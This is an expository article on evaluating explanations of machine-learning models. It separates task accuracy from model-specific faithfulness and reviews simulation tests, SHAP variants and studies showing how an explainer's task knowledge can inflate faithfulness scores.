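# Task accuracy and model-specific faithfulness in the evaluation of explanations

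## What is the difference between explaining a model and explaining its task?

Explainable AI is research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gave the output it did. Banks, hospitals and courts use models that are too complicated for anyone to follow, or that their makers keep secret. Some of the demand for explanations comes from law. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites the American Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European data-protection regulation. Many methods now produce explanations, but checking an explanation is harder than producing one, partly because a true statement about a model can look exactly like a true statement about the thing it predicts.

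A classifier takes facts about a case, called features, and outputs a category. For a loan applicant, the features might be income and past defaults. The label is the correct category, here whether the borrower in fact defaulted, and the task is to predict the label from the features. The target model is the model whose behaviour someone wants to understand. The explainer produces the explanation, and can be a statistical method, a person, a language model or the target model itself. An explanation is post-hoc if the explainer produces it after training has finished, without changing the model.

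Suppose a bank holds records of 1,000 past borrowers and has two classifiers. One, the income model, predicts default for everyone with a low income. The other, the history model, ignores income and predicts default for everyone who has defaulted before.

| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted | Income model predicts | History model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, past default | 300 | 240 | default | default |
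| Low income, clean record | 200 | 100 | default | repayment |
| High income, past default | 200 | 100 | repayment | default |
| High income, clean record | 300 | 60 | repayment | repayment |

Each model is right about 680 borrowers. The explanation "low income makes default likely" fits the borrowers, since 68% of those with low incomes defaulted, against 32% of the rest, and a gap of 30 points remains between people with the same credit record. It also fits the income model, but it is false of the history model, whose output never changes with an applicant's income. An applicant refused by the history model who believed the explanation, found a better-paid job and applied again would be refused again.

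### Three quantities called accuracy

The word "accuracy" turns up in this field for three different measurements, and the bank's example gives a number for each.

Task accuracy is accuracy on the labels, and it is 68% for both target classifiers. An explainer can have a task accuracy too, if it could do the task itself. A loan officer who judges by income alone would also be right 68% of the time.

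The remaining quantity is the accuracy of a simulator, which can be measured without labels. A simulator is a person or language model that reads an explanation and then predicts what the target model will output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a predictor and defines its accuracy as the share of test inputs on which it correctly simulates the target model. Simulation tests score explanations by this accuracy or a variant of it. A simulator that follows the explanation "low income makes default likely" would match the income model on all 1,000 borrowers and the history model on 600. The explanation is wrong about the history model, but the simulator still does better than a coin toss because the bank's low-income customers are more likely to have a past default.

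Earlier writers drew part of this distinction under other names. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) separates predictive accuracy, which is measured on a test set, from descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation method captures the relationships the model has learned. Phillips and colleagues separate decision accuracy from explanation accuracy, and point out that an explanation may or may not describe how the system reached its decision, whether or not the decision was right. Neither pair covers the explainer's own skill at the task. This hardly mattered when explainers were mostly formulas, because a formula for dividing up a prediction among its inputs contains no information about credit. A language model's training text contains a great deal about credit, so the model has a prior about who defaults before it receives any information about the classifier it is explaining.

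### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two criteria for judging explanations, plausibility and faithfulness, whose names they take from earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is a model with an attached text generator that was trained on explanations written by people. The generator's output will sound right, but nothing ties it to the model's computation. They write that the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning.

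They also give guidelines for testing faithfulness, one of which is that an evaluation should not use gold labels, the answers that people have supplied as correct. They argue that a user needs to interpret a model's wrong predictions just as much as its right ones, and that gold labels bring in human expectations of what the model *should* do. In the bank's table, for example, one hundred borrowers had low incomes and clean records, and defaulted. The history model wrongly predicted that all of them would repay, and the faithful explanation is that their records were clean. A grader who knows how the loans turned out will be tempted to prefer an explanation that emphasizes low income, which better explains the defaults but doesn't explain the model's predictions.

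Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need it explained. That leaves comparing explanations with what the model does. For an explanation that can itself make predictions, such as a short list of rules, the usual measure is fidelity, which is how often its predictions agree with the model's.

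Fidelity has its own weakness, because it assumes that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in existing practice but leave its merits for later debate. Rudin (2018) had already attacked it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, using the example of COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can closely match COMPAS even if COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations. Because the system is secret, she can say only that this is possible. More generally,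 agreement on outputs is evidence about a model's rule only to the extent that the test includes cases on which rival rules would disagree. For the bank's two models, those cases are the 400 borrowers in the middle rows of the table.

Model-specific faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the target model in particular, rather than any competent model of the same task. Nobody should expect an explanation to be perfectly faithful. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched its model completely would be the model itself, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring faithfulness on a graded scale instead of labeling explanations faithful or unfaithful.

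### Equally accurate models with different rules

The distinction matters in practice because, on real tabular data, good models of the same task often use substantially different rules. An account of the task may therefore not explain a particular model. For many datasets, there are many models that predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses describe one murder in four ways.

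Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, using loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The data has 23 features describing credit history and a label for default. They trained several kinds of model and measured how much each relied on particular features, using a method from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). The method is to shuffle a feature's values among the applicants and measure the factor by which the model's loss, its measure of error, grows. A value of 1.00 means that shuffling made no difference, and 1.18 means that the loss grew by 18%.

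| Model | Test accuracy | Reliance on external risk estimate | Reliance on credit inquiries in last six months | Reliance on share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (RBF kernel) | 0.727 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

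The accuracies are within 1.5 percentage points of one another, and each varies by about two points from one test sample to the next. The reliance figures, however, are very different. "You are using too much of your revolving credit" would be a good start on explaining the logistic regression's refusals but a bad start on explaining the additive model's. The reliance figures call for some caution, because shuffling one feature leaves any correlated features intact, and a model may still be getting the same information from those. Even so, nobody could work out the reliance figures from the accuracies.

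Rudin and colleagues trace the effect largely to noise. When two borrowers with identical features can have different outcomes, no rule gets every case right, and many rules get about the same number right. They add that it is easy to construct the opposite case, where a complicated function determines the labels without noise and very few models predict them well. A trained classifier is a fixed function, and they conclude that simplifying an already chosen model generally reduces accuracy, while simplifying a model of noisy labels may not. Many rules can therefore predict the labels well, but an explainer has to describe the one the target model uses.

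Models with similar accuracy can have different explanations. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, built 81 simulated datasets and kept the ten best models for each, all within 3% of one another in accuracy. They ranked each model's features with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the features. In one extreme case, a feature ranked first of 20 for one model and eleventh for another on the same dataset. On average, a feature's rank varied by only about a tenth of the length of the list. For many features, then, an explanation of one good model will also seem to fit another, which makes it harder to notice when an explanation doesn't fit.

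### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP itself has been the subject of a dispute over which of the two things an explanation ought to describe. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among its players. The players here are features. One reveals an applicant's features one at a time, records how far the model's expected output moves when a given feature is revealed, and averages over every possible order:

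φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, the sum runs over all M! orders, S is the set of features revealed before feature i, and v(S) is the expected output once the features in S are known. There are two competing ways to calculate this expected output. An observational calculation averages over cases that share the known values, so learning that someone has a low income also raises the chance that they have defaulted before. An interventional calculation sets the known values and breaks their connection with the other features.

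The history model outputs 1 when it predicts default and 0 when it predicts repayment. Its average output is 0.5 over all borrowers and 0.6 over low-income borrowers. For an applicant with a low income and a clean record, the observational calculation works as follows. Revealing income before the record raises the expected output by 0.1, and revealing it after the record changes nothing. Income therefore gets a Shapley value of +0.05, even though the model never reads it, and the clean record gets −0.55. The interventional calculation gives income 0 and the record −0.5.

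Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same thing in real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using survey records of 25,535 Americans. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index no credit because it was not an input. Observational Shapley values gave it some credit because it correlates with features the model does use. Some researchers had called crediting an unused feature a defect. Others had objected that the interventional method breaks correlations and so tests the model on combinations of features that no real person could have.

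Chen and colleagues answer that the choice depends on what the user wants to know. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model. To study this case, the researchers trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by the interventional and observational methods, and set the features to their average values in each order. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more. A cancer biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model. In a test with real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, observational values for a sparse linear model recovered more of the 40 than interventional values did. Switching to a linear model that spread its weights over correlated genes also improved recovery under the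 interventional method, so the choice of model can provide some of the same benefit. These tests used only linear models, and the biological outcome was artificial, but the argument does not depend on the size of the effects, because explaining the model and explaining the world are both reasonable aims.

A common mistake is to report an explanation of a model as an explanation of its task. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME, a related method, and judged that 42.5% of them read explanations of a model as facts about customers or markets. The share was 16.1% in leading journals. Their simulations suggest that such readings are often right but sometimes badly wrong, and that a model's accuracy does not reliably show when they are wrong. They recommend using the explanations to propose hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other methods.

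The opposite mistake is to present knowledge of the world as knowledge of a model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes task accuracy from model-specific faithfulness in these terms, found that a benchmark could reward this mistake. On three familiar tabular datasets, a language model that never queried the classifiers scored highest for faithfulness, at 0.74 where chance is 0.5.

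## How does a simulation test score an explanation?

A list of rules makes predictions that a tester can compare directly with the target model's. A paragraph of English does not, so a simulator has to read it and work out what it implies. With the bank's history model, one round of a simulation test would run like this:

1. The history model receives an applicant with a low income and a past default, and predicts default.
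2. The explainer gives a reason for that output, such as "this applicant has defaulted before".
3. The simulator reads the application, the output and the reason. It then receives a probe, here an applicant with a low income and a clean record, and predicts what the history model will output. Going by the explanation, it predicts repayment.
4. The tester runs the history model on the probe, and the model predicts repayment.
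5. The tester compares the two predictions. They match, so the simulator is right on this probe.

If the reason had been "this applicant has a low income", the simulator would have predicted default and been wrong. The explanation's score is the simulator's accuracy over many probes.

A simulation test takes its reference answer from the target model, even when the model is wrong, rather than from the labels. But the simulator may still make its prediction from knowledge of the task. A loan officer who expects people with clean records to repay would get this probe right without reading the explanation. The tester would still credit the explanation, because the tester sees only that the two predictions match.

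Asking people how convincing an explanation is takes less work than a simulation test, but it doesn't check whether the explanation fits the model's other answers. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A rater would find little wrong with this explanation. But when the researchers asked whether it was hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered no, although its explanation implied yes.

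Other metrics are computed by hiding the features that an explanation identifies as important and checking whether the model's score for its original output drops. These metrics need no simulator, so a simulator's prior cannot distort them, but they only suit explanations that pick out features. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, add that such metrics fix in advance how the model should behave on inputs constructed in one particular way. A simulation test can use any input, and the person reading the explanation predicts how the model will behave on it.

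### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tests of this kind in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, the simulator predicts the model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees the model's output on one input and predicts the output after someone edits that input.

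Hase and Bansal changed both the forward test and the counterfactual test. The original forward test showed people an input together with its explanation, but many methods produce explanations that make the output trivial to predict. LIME's explanation, for example, includes the probability that the model assigned to its output. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. The original counterfactual test asked people to edit an input until the output changed. Hase and Bansal instead gave people an edited input and asked them to predict the output, because this is easier to do at scale.

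An explanation can do well on one kind of simulation test and badly on another. In the synthetic experiments of *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), robust explanations, which change little between similar inputs, were best for counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation, faithful explanations and sparse ones, which mention few features, did equally well, but sparse ones did best under time pressure.

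### The first controlled experiment with people

According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier simulation test had isolated the effect of the explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, trained them, and paid them $15 an hour. They screened out two and excluded one who had finished implausibly fast. The remaining 29 gave 2,166 responses over 39 tests, since ten of them took a second test with a different method and dataset.

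There were two tasks, each with a neural network as the target model. One network judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive or negative and was right on 81% of test cases. The other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year and was right on 83%. The participants saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and lists the five features it selects, with their weights.
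- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar case from a stored set. It comes from a separate network that classifies by similarity, so here the target model is that network.
- Decision boundary shows a short series of edits that flips the output.
- Composite combines the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited inputs twice, once without and once with explanations of the model's outputs for the original inputs. Participants had to answer every item, so a method could not score well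 by applying to only a few easy cases.

The researchers also balanced the forward test so that right and wrong outputs of each class appeared equally often. Anyone who always gave the true label would therefore predict the model's output correctly half the time, though this precaution has limits. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits left the model's output unchanged.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The two columns on the right regroup the same responses by type of test. An asterisk marks p < .05.

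| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25* | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53* |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

LIME's gain on the census records (p = .014) is the best-known result. Both that gain and the 70.74% baseline pool forward and counterfactual tests. The gain's 95% confidence interval extends about nine points either way. Chance alone would produce about one statistically significant result among the table's 20 comparisons, and there are two. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously, and say that the other methods may help by amounts their sample was too small to detect.

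Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system had reached its output. LIME and Composite got the highest ratings on both tasks, although Composite produced no clear gain on either. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted success in the counterfactual test. On the census records, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. A modest link is still possible, but with evidence this uncertain, ratings are a poor substitute for the test.

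### Precision and generality

LIME and Anchor produce numbers and rules. A language model can explain itself in prose, and in 2023 Chen, Zhong and colleagues adapted counterfactual simulation to such explanations. A language model reads the explanation and writes a set C of follow-up questions. The simulator decides what the explanation implies about each one, and may decide that it implies nothing. Questions of that sort drop out, leaving a smaller set C\*. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the simulator is right:

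precision = (1/|C\*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

The sum runs over the questions x′ in C\*, h(x′) is the simulator's inference, o(x′) is the target model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. If an explanation lets the simulator infer answers to seven of ten questions, and six of those match the model's answers, precision is 6/7, or about 0.86.

An explanation could get perfect precision by covering almost nothing, so they pair this with a measure of breadth:

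generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″)

Here α is the similarity of two questions, such as their word overlap, and the average runs over all pairs in C\*. "Humans do not consume meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it has higher generality.

The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. On yes/no questions that need several facts to answer, precision was about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chain-of-thought explanations, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, were not substantially better than post-hoc explanations, which the model writes after answering. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, and the researchers conclude that training a model to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

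Human simulators had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and use their own knowledge for whatever it left out. From "omnivores can use chopsticks" they should infer that the model would say pigs can use chopsticks, because people know that pigs are omnivores. Checking what the model itself believed about pigs for each question would have taken far too long. Using their own knowledge lets outside information affect the score by design. Dropping the questions that an explanation does not settle gives some protection, but people often disagreed about which ones those were. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for the yes/no questions and 0.27 for a task about which of two replies people prefer. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, which encouraged later researchers to use language models as simulators.

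Chen and colleagues also checked that precision could detect bad explanations. They took questions that GPT models had answered correctly and made the models argue for the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This drop could reflect knowledge of the model or knowledge of the task, because each forced explanation argued for an answer that was both wrong and not the model's own.

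*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, extends the method from yes/no answers to longer texts. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so the researchers break an explanation into small units and check the new output for each one. If GPT-4 Turbo explains that a summary should include the key event, and the next article covers the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, the model's summary should mention the ceremony. Precision is then the share of units that appear in the new output.

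| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Chain of thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | Post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Chain of thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | Post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo's explanations gave people a reliable picture of how it summarizes news but not of how it gives medical advice. As a check, they gave the model its explanation and had it write new outputs. Precision rose to 1.00, so they attribute the low medical scores to the model not following its own explanations. But the medical test had other problems. Annotators judged that GPT-4 Turbo had split the medical explanations correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for news, and the explanations covered only 52 of the 90 medical follow-up cases, compared with 74 of 76 for news.

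There is a different reason to question the high scores for news. Almost any competent summary of an article about an opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, so an editor could have predicted this without seeing GPT-4 Turbo's explanation. The experiment did not measure how often editors could make such predictions without an explanation.

### What the gain adds

Measuring the simulator's accuracy both with and without the explanation deals with part of this problem. Simulatability gain is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Hase and Bansal's table reports this gain. Precision has no counterpart to the accuracy without the explanation.

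Suppose the simulator is a loan officer who expects everyone with a past default to default again. Without an explanation, she correctly predicts the history model's output for all 1,000 of the bank's borrowers and the income model's output for 600. After reading a true explanation of each model's rule, she correctly predicts both models' outputs for all 1,000. Her accuracy with the explanation is 100% for both models, even though she didn't need the explanation to predict the history model. The gain in accuracy is 40 percentage points for the income model and zero for the history model, so measuring the gain excludes what she could already predict.

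The gain can also be low even when an explanation is good. Both explanations she read were true, but for one of them her predictions had no room to improve. Normalized simulatability gain addresses this by dividing the gain by the largest possible gain.

A positive gain also doesn't show that the simulator learned about the target model. If the loan officer were replaced by someone who knew nothing about credit and guessed by tossing a coin, the baseline would be 50% on either model. The false explanation that the history model decides by income matches that model on 600 of the 1,000 borrowers, so it would still earn a gain of 10 points. Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of what the simulator already knew about the task, but not the effect of the task knowledge that the explanation supplies.

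Some researchers have used an algorithm as the simulator so they can control what it knows. For forward simulation, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains the algorithm on inputs paired with explanations, and trains a baseline version on the inputs alone. For counterfactual simulation, it uses artificial data and trains a new target model on a different function for every example, so the simulator cannot rely on having learned how one model behaves.

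### People and language models as simulators

Most recent studies use a general-purpose language model as the simulator because it is cheap and can judge thousands of probes. Such a simulator also has a great deal of prior knowledge. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared language models with people on the same kind of yes/no questions that Chen and colleagues used.

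The study collected answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3, and produced seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the sets freely. The other four used controlled changes: swapping a key word for a related one, changing "all" to "some", adding background facts, or adding an if-clause that reverses a condition. Two simulators, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, then predicted the models' answers to the follow-up questions, with and without the explanations.

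| Simulator | Gain from chain of thought | Gain from post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

The researchers attribute the difference between the simulators to the stronger one having less room to improve, since it already predicted well without explanations. On the questions with added background, its accuracy before explanations averaged 63%, compared with 41% for the weaker one.

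The human part of the study used GPT-4's explanations and 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models. They were told emphatically to guess the robot's answer, not give their own opinion. The explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700, but raised their average confidence in their predictions from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

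| Follow-up questions | Human accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Condition reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Background added | 76% | 82% |
| Related word | 76% | 80% |
| "All" changed to "some" and similar | 82% | 84% |

The choice of probes affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. Before reading any explanation, participants were 82% accurate on one set of probes and below 50% on another. According to their written comments, participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. They needed no explanation for many near-paraphrases, because they assumed the model would repeat its answer. Some participants gave up a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

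Language models seemed to gain much more than people in large part because of the scoring. The volunteers had to choose yes or no every time, while the language models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error. In a typical condition, where GPT-4 wrote both the chain of thought and the follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%. But the share of questions it attempted also rose, from 56.6% to 91.4%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. Across all 42 conditions with this simulator, accuracy on attempted questions rose by less than three points on average.

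Keeping the same accuracy over many more questions is still an improvement if the extra questions were harder. But no one knows how well the simulator would have done on them if it had been forced to guess the first time, as people were. The 30-point gain therefore combines better predictions with a greater willingness to predict. On the items that people also judged, the language-model simulator's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so its gains are weak evidence of how much people gain.

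### Explanations borrowed from another model

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, comes closest to measuring how much of a gain is specific to the target model. It compares two families of explanation for three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions have no answer in the passage. Each of the 1,204 test items pairs two questions about the same passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, sees the model's answer to the first question and predicts the model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

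One family of explanations is rationales the models wrote themselves, either as chain of thought or after answering. The other starts from MExGen, a method that alters parts of a passage, measures how the model's answer changes, and ranks sentences and words by their influence. A fixed template turns the ranking into an English statement of which sentence or word the model mainly relied on. In one variant, GPT-4o mini rewrites this statement to make it more fluent. The table shows the gain in exact matches between predicted and actual answers, in percentage points.

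| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The plain template that quoted a whole sentence did much better than the polished version, so fluency did not help. A randomly chosen sentence gave a gain of only 4.5 points for Llama, which suggests that ranking the sentences by influence contributed something. The gains also depend heavily on the simulator. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from Llama's most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from chain of thought remained high at 17.9.

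These gains may also reflect something other than knowledge of the model. In the paper's formal description, the simulator sees the passage, but the prompts in the appendix contain only the questions and the answer. If those prompts are complete, an explanation that quotes the passage gives the simulator text it can use to answer the second question itself. That would help it predict any model that reads competently.

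Hong and Roth tested for this kind of help by giving the simulator one model's chain of thought and having it predict another model's answers. Each column below is a target model, and the figures are again gains in exact matches.

| Reasoning written by | Llama's answers | Mistral's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

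Each model's own reasoning improved predictions of its answers the most, but reasoning from another model gave between 79% and 98% of that gain. On a looser measure that counts overlapping words, Mistral's reasoning was slightly better than Qwen's own for predicting Qwen's answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain from chain of thought comes from information about the task, and a smaller part is specific to the model.

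They find some support for the model-specific part in a separate experiment, in which they trained a small student model to imitate a target model's answers. Adding the target's chain of thought to the training material improved the imitation by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral, whereas templates based on influential sentences or words had almost no effect. They argue that leaked answers cannot easily explain this, since the student does not see the explanations during the test. But training on worked reasoning may also make the student better at reading in general, which would increase its agreement with any model that reads well.

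Reasoning that transfers well from one model to another may still be true of the target, because two models can read a passage in the same way. But Llama's own reasoning scored 24 points as an explanation of Llama, and the simulator could have gained 19 of those points from Mistral's reasoning and almost 23 from Qwen's.

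## How can knowledge of the task pass for knowledge of the model?

A classifier that has learned from data is usually right. An explainer that has never consulted the classifier can still know enough about loans or diabetes for its explanation to lead a simulator to answers that are usually right too. Many of the two sets of answers will therefore match, just as two students who each get most answers right on a true-or-false exam will hand in similar answer sheets even if they have never met.

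### How often two good predictors agree

Let a be the task accuracy of the target model and b the task accuracy of a guesser, who predicts the target model's output simply by answering the task. The guesser could be a simulator that relies on its prior, or one that follows an explanation containing only knowledge of the task. With two classes, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the guesser matches the target model whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, then

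agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a target model has an accuracy of 0.85 and a guesser who knows nothing about the model has an accuracy of 0.80, both are right on 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases and both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%. The guesser therefore matches 71% of the model's outputs, whereas a coin flip would match 50%.

Real errors need not be independent. Let q be the share of cases that both get wrong. They disagree when only the model is wrong, which happens on 1 − a − q of cases, or when only the guesser is wrong, which happens on 1 − b − q. That leaves

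agreement = a + b − 1 + 2q

In the example, q can range from 0 to 0.15, the model's error rate, so agreement can range from 0.65 to 0.95. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 invented cases.

| Overlap of errors | Both right | Both wrong | Only model right | Only guesser right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 650 | 0 | 200 | 150 | 65% |
| Independent | 680 | 30 | 170 | 120 | 71% |
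| As large as possible | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 95% |

The two accuracies guarantee the first 65%. Anything above that depends on how many mistakes the guesser shares with the model.

A predictor can make the same mistakes as a model without any access to it. Among the bank's 1,000 borrowers, 60 people with low incomes and past defaults repaid their loans, and 60 with high incomes and clean records defaulted. The income model and the history model both got all 120 wrong, because these borrowers did the opposite of what their records suggested. If the two models' errors were independent, they would share about 102 mistakes and agree on about 565 borrowers, but they share 120 and agree on 600. As Rudin and colleagues argue, this kind of noise allows good models to use different rules. It also causes competent predictors to make some of the same mistakes. In the extreme case, two copies of the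 best possible rule for a noisy task would agree every time, however inaccurate they were.

Adding more classes would help little. With ten classes and independent errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, agreement in the example would fall only from 0.71 to 0.68, because nearly all of it comes from cases where the guesser and the model are both right. Chance agreement would fall to 0.10, so extra classes lower a bad guesser's agreement much more than a good one's.

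### Balancing the probes

Hase and Bansal balanced the probes in their forward test so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. The guesser matches the model's correct outputs by being right and its wrong outputs only by being wrong. In the example with independent errors, the guesser matches 0.80 of the correct outputs and 0.20 of the wrong ones, which averages to 0.50, or chance. The result is the same for any guesser accuracy b, because b and 1 − b average to one half.

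It no longer works if the errors overlap. In general,

balanced score = ½ [(a + b − 1 + q)/a + q/(1 − a)]

With the largest possible overlap, q is 0.15. The guesser then matches every wrong output and 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of the correct ones, for a balanced score of about 0.97, slightly higher than its unbalanced score of 0.95. Balancing removes the agreement that comes from both parties giving the right answer, but not the agreement that comes from shared mistakes. It also gives those mistakes more weight, because wrong outputs go from 15% of the cases to half of the probes.

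The bank's figures fall between these extremes. A loan officer who judges by income alone matches the history model on 480 of the 680 borrowers the model gets right and 120 of the 320 it gets wrong. Her balanced score is 54%, four points above a coin flip, because she and the model have the same expectations about untypical borrowers.

Mayne and colleagues use a different kind of balance, including a mix of true labels in each set of probes so that a simulator cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. A simulator that knows the task can still do well. If it were right 80% of the time on each label, it would match an 85% accurate model's answers 71% of the time, assuming their errors were independent.

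Balancing by correctness also has practical drawbacks. It requires labels and enough wrong outputs, and a model with 99% accuracy makes only ten errors in every thousand cases. A balanced score is also a less useful measure of how well an explanation would serve people on ordinary cases, where the model is usually right.

### Why familiar tables make guessing easy

Kim and colleagues' top scorer on the familiar tables was a tool-free explainer, a language model that explains the classifiers without querying them. They attribute its high score to what language models already know about the datasets. These are three tables on diabetes, repeat offending and credit, with features such as glucose, number of prior crimes and loan amount. Most people could say whether higher glucose or more prior crimes points to higher or lower risk without having seen any classifier. Such knowledge was very useful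 for scoring well, because an explanation got credit for predicting whether an edit would raise or lower the classifier's estimated probability. The statement "Higher glucose raises the predicted risk" is true of any classifier that has learned the usual relationship, so it earns credit, but an explainer could have written it without checking the classifier.

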